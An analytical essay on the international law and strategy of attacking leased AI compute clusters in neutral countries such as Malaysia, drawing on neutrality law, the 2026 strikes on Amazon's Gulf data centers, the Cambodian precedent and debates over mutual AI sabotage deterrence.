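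States and scholars disagree about how strictly the duties of neutrality still bind. *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) argues that every state outside a conflict must be neutral, even if it thinks one side is fighting illegally, unless duties under the UN Charter take priority. Others think neutrality has been optional since 1945. Supporters of "qualified" neutrality, including the United States, think a neutral state may help the victim of aggression. Under that view, Malaysia could favor whichever side it judged to be the victim, while under Tang's it would have to treat both sides alike.

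Hague Convention V, also from 1907, contains the main rules on neutrality in land war (text available from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library and the International Committee of the Red Cross). It was written with troops and telegraphs in mind, so the last column below is interpretation.

| Article | Rule of 1907 | Possible meaning for a leased cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral territory is inviolable | Neither side may attack it |
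| 3 | A warring state may not set up a military communications station on neutral soil, or use for purely military purposes one that it set up before the war and that is closed to the public | Could forbid a cluster reserved for the Chinese military |
| 5 | The neutral must not allow such acts | Malaysia would have to close that cluster |
| 7 | The neutral need not stop exports of arms to either side | Malaysia could let private firms sell chips to China |
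| 8 | The neutral need not restrict either side's use of telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment, public or private | Could let Malaysia leave rented clusters alone |
| 9 | Any such restrictions must apply equally to both sides | Malaysia could not cut off only Chinese users |
| 10 | Resisting a violation by force is not a hostile act | Malaysia could shoot down incoming missiles and stay neutral |

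### Is a rented cluster like a telegraph cable?

Whether Malaysia must stop a Chinese military user depends largely on the scope of Article 8. A cable carries messages, while a cluster processes data and sends back a result. If the Chinese military rented chips in Johor to pick targets from satellite images, it would be carrying out part of its war effort on Malaysian soil.

The most influential attempt to adapt the rules is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, written by a group of legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defense center. The manual is not binding, but its Rule 150 forbids warring states to direct cyber operations against infrastructure in neutral territory. Under Rule 153, if a neutral state fails to stop one side from using its territory for hostile operations, the other side may take the steps needed to stop them.

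States have since published their own views, which CCDCOE's *Neutrality* collects. They largely agree that a warring state can send data through a neutral country's public networks. Austria, the Czech Republic, France and the United States accept this, although France and the Czech Republic add that it must not affect the neutral state. Denmark is stricter and assumes that warring states may not use neutral infrastructure for acts of war.

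Several governments treat using a neutral country's computers differently from sending data through its cables. Under the Czech position, the clearest of these, a neutral may not let either side use cyber infrastructure on its territory for military purposes, except for open networks such as the internet. A rented cluster is not an open network, since only the paying customer can use it. Costa Rica says a neutral must not knowingly allow hostile use, and Austria extends the duty to activities that the neutral should have known about. Both accept that a neutral can't monitor everything. Malaysia doesn't know who rents most of its chips, so an accuser might have to tell it about the hostile use before it had a duty to act.

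These positions point toward excluding military computing from Article 8, but only a few states have published such positions, and none of those cited is a Southeast Asian host. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) notes that China, Russia and Cuba dispute whether the law of war, including neutrality law, applies to cyberspace at all.

The duty of equal treatment would create a problem for Washington. Italy and the Netherlands both think a neutral can't deny one side access to its computer systems while serving the other. For telegraph companies, Article 9 goes further by requiring the neutral to make sure that private owners are impartial too. If that rule covered cloud companies, Malaysia could not let Oracle cut off Chinese users of a Johor data center while serving the US military from the same site. Malaysia's consent would resolve the legal problem with a US strike on a cluster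 there in peacetime, but giving that consent during a war would break Malaysia's neutrality.

### When does a data center become a military target?

Even if an attacker is legally allowed to use force in the host country, it may attack only military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts this definition.

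Lawyers had to apply the test to cloud computing in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers, and Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes it similarly. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) concludes that commercial data centers supporting military AI may be lawful targets in some circumstances, and scholars interviewed by The Intercept (2026) expressed similar views.

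The fullest analysis is Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A data center is a military objective if an army is using it, or will use it, to process intelligence, plan operations or run military AI. A contract between the operator and the army is not enough by itself. If there is doubt, the attacker must presume the data center is civilian and can't attack it to find out how it is used.

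Just Security argues that a data center isn't a lawful target merely because someone trained a military model there in the past. A cluster in Johor that was training a model for the Chinese military could therefore be a target until the run ended. Once the developer had copied the model to China and gone back to commercial work, bombing the cluster would no longer offer the same military advantage. If the cluster was running the model for the military, it would remain a target for as long as it did so.

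A commercial model that the Chinese military might adopt one day is a much weaker basis for an attack, because the advantage of destroying it is speculative. The United States accepts more kinds of targets than most states do, including some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that fund it. An American lawyer might argue that a major AI developer also qualifies. Most other governments would probably reject that argument, because it could make almost any profitable company a target.

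### Many customers in one building

An attacker must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is difficult to judge for data centers because customers share them and governments disagree about what to count as harm.

The United States and Israel treat a building that can't be attacked in parts as a single military objective, so they don't count damage to the civilian servers inside, but the ICRC does. Suppose 50 of the 500 racks in the Aolani plan were doing military work and the other 450 were serving shops and hospitals. At about $5 million a rack, the attacker would have to weigh as much as $2.25 billion of damage to civilian hardware under the ICRC's approach, and none under the American one.

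Under both approaches, the attacker has to count harm to technicians in the building and people nearby, as well as any foreseeable deaths or injuries from a service failing. For example, the attacker has to consider what would happen to patients if a hospital lost the system that tracks their medicines. Inconvenience, such as customers being locked out of a banking app, doesn't count. In practice, an attacker may have little idea which services a data center supports, because operators keep this secret for security reasons.

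The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. In the ICRC's view, an attacker that could disable the 50 military racks without destroying the other 450 would have to do so.

### How a cyber operation changes the analysis

A cyber operation against the cluster would be easier to justify than a missile, but it would not automatically be lawful. Most states that have published a view judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its scale and effects. Destroying thousands of chips by remote command would probably be a use of force, as bombing them would be. Locking ByteDance out of its accounts for a week probably would not, though the Netherlands has said that very serious economic harm might qualify.

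An operation below that level can still violate the host's sovereignty. France considers a cyberattack on its systems a breach of sovereignty, while Britain doubts that international law has a separate rule against violating sovereignty. Corrupting a training run in Johor would therefore be illegal in the French view and possibly lawful in the British one. A state may take otherwise unlawful countermeasures against a state that has wronged it, but Malaysia would not have wronged anyone by permitting a legal lease, so the attacker could not use this justification in peacetime.

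During a war, the relaxed rules about sending data through neutral networks don't cover an attack on the neutral's own computers. Spillover is treated more leniently. If an operation against a cluster in China accidentally disrupted one in Malaysia, the Tallinn experts would weigh the effects case by case and probably tolerate trivial ones. Costa Rica would forbid an operation reasonably expected to cause incidental harm in a neutral state. Israel has questioned whether the rule that neutral territory is inviolable applies in cyberspace.

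### A leased cluster in peacetime

Suppose ByteDance is training a frontier model on 36,000 rented chips in Johor, and a rival government believes the next version could give China a decisive military advantage. The rival asks Malaysia to stop the training run, Malaysia refuses, and the rival prepares a missile strike.

The strike would violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Malaysia has not consented, the Security Council has not authorized force, and nobody has carried out or is about to launch an armed attack. The rival's best argument is that the strike is its last chance to stop a future threat, which is essentially what Israel argued about Osirak. The "unable or unwilling" doctrine doesn't help the rival, because it applies when a state fails to stop armed attacks from its territory, and Malaysia has only refused to stop a commercial project.

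The strike would also start an armed conflict between the rival and Malaysia, and in that conflict the data center would be a civilian object. Deliberately bombing it would break the law of war as well as the Charter. Malaysia could claim compensation, as Iraq was entitled to do after Osirak. It could also defend itself and ask other states for help. If it asked China, China would have a legal basis for using force on Malaysia's behalf.

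A cyber operation that paused the run without damaging anything might not violate the ban on force, but states that share France's position on sovereignty would still consider it unlawful.

### The same cluster in a war

Suppose the United States and China are at war over Taiwan, Malaysia is neutral, and the Chinese military is using the cluster to choose targets. The United States can claim to be lawfully defending Taiwan or its own forces, though that claim is open to dispute because most states don't recognize Taiwan as a state.

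The cluster is now a military objective, but Malaysia's territory is still inviolable. The United States would first have to show Malaysia what the cluster was doing and give it a reasonable chance to stop the work. If Malaysia closed the account, force would be unnecessary. If it refused, it would be in breach of its duties as the Czech Republic and Costa Rica interpret them, and the United States could act under Rule 153 of the Tallinn Manual. Malaysia could reply that Article 8 allows it not to restrict private computing services.

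Even if Malaysia were in breach, lawyers disagree about whether that would justify a missile strike. On the older view, neutrality law lets a warring state attack the enemy's operations on neutral soil when the neutral state won't stop them. CCDCOE notes that any such attack must also comply with the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that giving weapons or logistical support to one side is not by itself an armed attack, so hosting the computers would not make Malaysia an attacker. The United States would have to argue that the cluster was part of China's own armed attack and that self-defense against China extended to it. That argument would be fairly strong if the cluster were guiding missiles hour by hour, but weak if it were handling the army's payroll.

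The United States would then have to choose the least harmful method that would work. A cyber operation against the racks used for targeting would be much easier to justify than bombing the building. A missile strike might be lawful if the cyber operation failed, the targeting was causing deaths, and the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

If ByteDance was using the cluster only to train a commercial model, Malaysia would have no duty to stop the work during the war, and the building would still be civilian unless there was good evidence that the Chinese military was going to use it or the model. Under existing law, the case for attacking a cluster is therefore much stronger if it is already helping an army fight than if it is still training a model that could become dangerous later, the situation that most concerns MAIM's supporters.

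## What would an attack in a third country cost, and would the threat be believed?

An attack on a data center in a third country would probably do the United States far more harm than good, because Washington could take away much of the same computing power without force. Chinese leaders know this, so they would have little reason to believe a threat to bomb a cluster in Johor. A threat to cut off their access is much more credible because US officials have already begun to do so.

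### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS confirmed structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting in notices quoted in *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press story (Chan, 2026).

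AWS divides each cloud region into at least three physically separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the attacks disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so customers' standard recovery plans did not work. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

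Most customers recovered by moving to data centers elsewhere. AWS told them to restore their backups in other regions, and within days the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were running again, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. EnterpriseAM restored its own website the same way, though its staff had to recover some missing data from local copies. The bank ADCB's app was still down.

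The data centers themselves took much longer to recover, and some never did. Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again in late March, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. In early April, Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an "Iranian attack", and the Financial Times identified the company as Amazon, according to Yahoo Finance's *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*. AWS then expected the UAE repairs to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

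In July, after a truce broke down, Iran claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported no independent confirmation. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. AWS planned to replace the damaged equipment but gave no date (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

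An AI developer would find it harder to move its work to other servers than a bank did. A banking app can run on almost any spare servers, but few operators have thousands of connected chips idle, so a developer might wait months for somewhere to continue training. The Gulf attacks were effective when measured by lost capacity, but Tom's Hardware noted that the risk of renewed fighting made it dangerous for Amazon to begin repairs. To keep a Malaysian site out of use in the same way, the United States would have to keep threatening Malaysia.

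Iran may not have known what the data centers it hit were used for. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) reports that the semi-official Fars news agency described the Bahrain attack as a way to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defense think tank RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used those buildings. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers, and they can move a customer's work between sites. American officials would know more about Chinese tenants in Johor, especially once operators have applied for licenses, but a developer could still move its most important work before a missile arrived.

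The UAE responded to Iran's attack on an American company by moving closer to the United States. In May, its ambassador in Washington said it was "doubling down" on American technology, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). The investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar, while most of the big American technology companies said little about their plans.

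Soliman's conclusion that Iran failed to scare investors away was reasonable in May, but fighting later resumed and AWS gave up on its Bahrain data. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that by September OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its planned fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, and that the UAE was considering underground data centers. The lease delay may have other causes.

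The UAE's response suggests that an American attack in Southeast Asia could backfire. Iran hit American property in countries that depend on American protection, and those countries stayed aligned with the United States. If the United States hit a cluster that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia, a similar reaction would push Malaysia toward China.

### The Cambodian sanctuaries

The United States has attacked an enemy's bases in a neutral country before. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces kept bases and supply depots just inside Cambodia, whose ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, was too weak to expel them. From March 1969 to May 1970, American B-52s secretly dropped over 100,000 tons of bombs on these areas in more than 3,600 sorties. American officials later argued that Sihanouk had quietly accepted the bombing, a claim historians dispute. General Lon Nol overthrew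 him in March 1970, and at the end of April American and South Vietnamese troops crossed into Cambodia.

That June, President Richard Nixon reported that the troops had captured nearly 23,000 individual weapons and 14 million pounds of rice. The losses set back communist operations in the south of the country and gave the United States time to withdraw more soldiers. But the enemy's main headquarters escaped, and its forces moved deeper into Cambodia. In the spring of 1972, communist divisions attacked South Vietnam from Cambodia again.

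About 340 Americans and more than 600 South Vietnamese soldiers died in the 1970 operation. It set off protests across the United States, and National Guardsmen shot dead four students at Kent State University in Ohio. Congress then passed a law barring American ground troops from Cambodia. The New York Times had reported the secret bombing within two months of its start. Cambodia suffered far more than the United States. The war spread through the country, and the Khmer Rouge, who took power in 1975, caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million people. Historians disagree about how much the American bombing helped the Khmer Rouge win.

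The comparison with rented servers is weak. The Cambodian bases supplied soldiers who were already fighting Americans, while civilians run the clusters in Johor with Malaysia's permission. Malaysia could also turn off a data center's electricity, whereas Sihanouk could not remove the North Vietnamese army. North Vietnam could get new rifles from China and the Soviet Union, but ByteDance could not easily replace 36,000 Nvidia chips. An attack on a cluster might therefore do more lasting damage than the attacks on the border bases did, with a much weaker justification.

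Cambodia shows that attacking a sanctuary can work militarily for a year or two and still fail politically, and that the attacker can lose control of what happens to the host country afterward.

### What the United States would lose

Chinese companies mostly rent their overseas compute, so an attack on it would mainly destroy other people's property. Epoch AI estimates DayOne's Johor site at 584,000 H100e, equivalent to roughly 240,000 B300 chips, which would cost about $17 billion at the price per chip in the Aolani plan. If this is the cluster that ByteDance shares with Oracle, a U.S. strike would destroy billions of dollars of American hardware. ByteDance would lose its lease but would also stop paying rent.

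The owners might have to bear the loss themselves. According to News Quantified's *Amazon.com Inc loses $150M after drones hit*, which repeats a Forbes report, Amazon gave its Gulf customers about $150 million in credits, and insurance didn't cover the damage. An insurance specialist told Forbes that policies typically exclude war. After an attack in Johor, lenders would probably charge more to finance every data center in the region, including those that serve Microsoft or Google.

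Any fighting in Johor would threaten shipping and flights in neighboring Singapore, one of the world's busiest trading centers. Singapore also lets American ships and aircraft use its bases under an agreement that runs until 2035, and the US military would badly need those bases in a war with China. Singapore sanctioned Russia for invading Ukraine, so it would find it very hard to keep the bases open to the United States just after an American bombing of Malaysia. Britain and Australia would also be in an awkward position because of their defense arrangements with Malaysia and Singapore.

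A U.S. attack on a data center in Japan is close to unthinkable. The United States has a treaty obligation to defend Japanese territory and bases tens of thousands of troops there. Chinese officials would not believe a U.S. threat to bomb Datasection's servers to stop Tencent from using them.

| Where the chips are | Who would own most of what an attack destroyed | Washington's milder option | Main political cost |
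|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's cluster in Johor | Probably Oracle and its landlord | Order Oracle to close the accounts | Destroying an American company's property |
| A local operator in Malaysia | Malaysian and foreign investors | Withhold new chips and press the government | A break with Malaysia and danger to Singapore |
| Datasection in Japan | Japanese investors | Ask the Japanese government | An attack on a treaty ally |
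| Indosat in Indonesia | An Indonesian telecom company and its shareholders | Withhold new chips and press the government | Hostility from Southeast Asia's largest country |
| A Chinese-owned site with Chinese chips | A Chinese company | Press the host government | A break with the host, for a few thousand chips at most |

An attack might lead other host countries to refuse Chinese customers, as Washington wants, but Washington can already encourage that by controlling the supply of chips. Bombing would give those countries a reason to treat the United States as the greater danger, and some already lean toward China. In a 2024 survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, about three quarters of Malaysian respondents, mostly officials, academics and business people, said Southeast Asia should align with China if it had to pick one power.

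China could also retaliate. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, weapons and some chipmaking equipment, and in 2025 it showed it was willing to restrict exports. It could also follow the American example and attack data centers that US companies use in third countries. US companies have much more AI compute than Chinese ones, some of it in the Gulf, Europe and Asia, so they would have more to lose if such attacks became normal. TechSpot notes that Iran has already threatened the planned Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle are backing.

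### How much would an attack abroad add?

The benefit of an attack should include only the computing power that Washington couldn't remove by other means. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100e abroad. Oracle's Johor cluster could account for 300,000 to 600,000 of that, depending on how much of the cluster ByteDance uses, and Washington can order Oracle to stop serving ByteDance. Tencent's chips in Japan provide about 36,000 more, which the Japanese government would probably cut off in a war.

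This leaves about 390,000 to 690,000 H100e, or 14 to 24 percent of all the compute available to Chinese companies. Some of it is in the United States and Europe, where it could be cut off without an attack. The rest belongs to many operators in several countries, most of whom would probably give in if their chip supplies were threatened. To take compute from those who didn't, the United States might have to attack several countries that had not attacked it.

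The case for using force would be stronger if a single defiant operator had a very large cluster and a developer was weeks away from finishing something dangerous on it. There is no public evidence that such a cluster exists. Aolani's cluster would have come closest, but Nvidia has suspended the shipments it would need.

### Deterrence when part of the target is abroad

Most of the debate about MAIM, the idea that fear of sabotage deters bids for AI dominance, assumes that China would be the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* explicitly assumes that the United States is ahead and China has a reason to attack, though it says much of the logic would also apply if the roles were reversed.

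An American threat to attack Chinese compute would be harder to believe than a Chinese threat to attack American compute. Before risking a war, an American president would have to be convinced that China was about to pull ahead despite having far less compute than the United States.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work, because a developer can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training to another one. Chinese companies would have great trouble rebuilding while chips are so scarce, so they would depend more on moving training, for example to a cluster abroad. The objection is therefore strongest for ByteDance, which already has overseas suppliers, and weakest for DeepSeek, which has no known large cluster outside China.

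They also argue that the target could deter the attack by threatening to escalate, possibly even with nuclear weapons. A strike in Malaysia would carry less risk of escalation than one in Inner Mongolia, because it would not hit the territory of a nuclear power. On that point alone, a threat against overseas clusters is easier to believe than a threat against China. But an attack limited to those clusters would leave Chinese companies with nearly two thirds of their compute, so it would be a poor way to stop a determined national project.

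Soon after the proposal appeared, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, criticized it in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three argues that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

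That is a serious objection to a campaign against data centers all over China, but it applies less well to a few sites abroad. Iran used conventional weapons to put much of two AWS regions out of service for more than six months, even though Gulf air defenses stopped about 95 percent of its drones, according to Soliman. In a third country, the political obstacles to an attack are much greater than the military ones.

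Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to Hendrycks and Khoja, who reply that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that threatening to sabotage it can be proportionate self-defense. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the target is the state making the bid, but it doesn't justify attacking Malaysia, which would not be seeking dominance and might not know what its tenant was doing.

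In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, examines what such threats would require. The paper cites a 2023 article in which MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a treaty whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A key assumption, according to MIRI, is that outsiders can watch for a dangerous level of AI progress and interrupt it in a way that prevents the next step.

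Overseas compute makes it harder both to observe a rival's AI progress and to interrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is difficult even in the simpler case of two competing states. When the chips are abroad, a state must also find out which tenant is using them and for what. To interrupt the work, it must act in several countries at nearly the same time, because otherwise the developer can copy its model from one site to the next.

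A treaty could solve more of this problem than a unilateral threat. If Malaysia joined, it could require operators to identify their tenants and could shut off a violator itself. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by a contributor to the original proposal, suggests that states might agree to concentrate their compute and disclose where it is and how it is being used. Such an agreement would have to cover Chinese leases in Johor as well as data centers in China.

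Mueller has since proposed relying less on such threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its own AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The United States would have less reason to consider bombing a neutral country to prevent a Chinese breakthrough if it were better able to withstand one.

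### A refuge, a hostage or a side issue

Overseas compute would weaken the American threat if Chinese developers could lose their data centers at home and carry on abroad. To do that, they would need operators to keep serving them for months, payments to get through, and the surviving clusters to be large enough to matter. But Washington could shut off Oracle's cluster, the best one for frontier training, within days.

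Third-country data centers are therefore more useful to China as a refuge for finishing a model than for sustaining a long program. A government planning to delay China by several years should worry less about them than one trying to stop a particular model within weeks.

Washington could also use overseas compute as leverage by threatening to cut off China's access to it. This threat would be milder and more believable than a threat of force, because cutting off a customer kills nobody and officials can reverse the decision. Losing access would hurt at least some Chinese developers, such as Moonshot, which appears to depend heavily on chips abroad.

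A threat to cut off access works only if Chinese companies still have access they are afraid of losing and believe they can keep it if their government behaves as Washington wants. Thomas Schelling, the economist and Cold War deterrence theorist, stressed that a threat needs this kind of assurance because a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. If BIS refuses most licenses under the November 2026 rule, Chinese developers will have little left to lose. Approving some short leases would preserve both the threat and a reward for complying.

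The threat to attack these data centers also loses force over time, as developers take finished models home and the chips age. In a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing might also accept a few months' delay for its commercial labs. The threat could influence a negotiation over AI but is unlikely to decide a war.

The remaining possibility is that overseas compute matters little to deterrence, because the decisive work would happen in China or because Chinese companies would lose access before any fighting. This fits poorly with past practice, since Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained some of their best models abroad, but it fits a future state-led project much better. If the Chinese government believed it was close to a decisive military advantage, it would be strange for it to train the model on chips that an American company could monitor and switch off.

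Even then, overseas chips would help indirectly. A company that serves foreign users from Johor can use more of its chips at home for research, and it can test ideas abroad before using them in a secret project. Losing access would slow this supporting work, but bombing Johor would not stop the main project, which would be in China.

Each of the three readings can be right for a different developer and period. In early 2026, leases were legal and growing, so overseas compute was mostly a hostage that Washington had not yet tried to use. It could still be a refuge in a short crisis for a developer with a willing local operator. As Washington restricts access further, overseas compute becomes closer to a side issue, and any threat of force increasingly has to be aimed at China itself.

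### Would fear push Chinese companies abroad or home?

Fear of an attack on China would give Chinese companies a reason to move computing abroad, but they also worry about losing access to chips in other countries, which is a reason to keep it at home. So far the worry about access appears much stronger. Chinese companies are reportedly shifting part of their budgets to domestic chips, and there is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has leased chips abroad to protect itself from an attack on China.

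Their behavior makes sense given the risks they face. Washington has tightened its export rules several times, and it has never bombed a data center in China. A company that wanted protection from bombs would also have trouble finding a safe host. Washington can pressure almost any country that can still get new Nvidia chips in large numbers, because it can withhold them. A country willing to defy Washington would have to rely on Chinese chips, which are scarce, or on smuggled ones.

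Keeping backups in another region costs far less than renting a second cluster, and AWS customers who had them recovered much better from the Gulf attacks than those who didn't. One adviser quoted by Semafor recommends contracts that would let operators move critical AI systems to allied countries within minutes of a disruption. A Chinese developer could keep encrypted copies of its models and code abroad without moving its training there. But Beijing may object to storing China's most valuable models abroad, where the host country or an American spy agency might try to steal them.

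If the threat of attack became more believable, the Chinese government would probably respond mainly at home, by spreading data centers across more provinces and building some underground. Wildeford and Delaney expect motivated military projects to consider hardened sites. These measures would be expensive and would not ease the chip shortage, but they would keep the most important work out of US legal reach. American threats of force, like limits on leasing, would then leave fewer Chinese-used chips in countries where the United States could switch them off peacefully.
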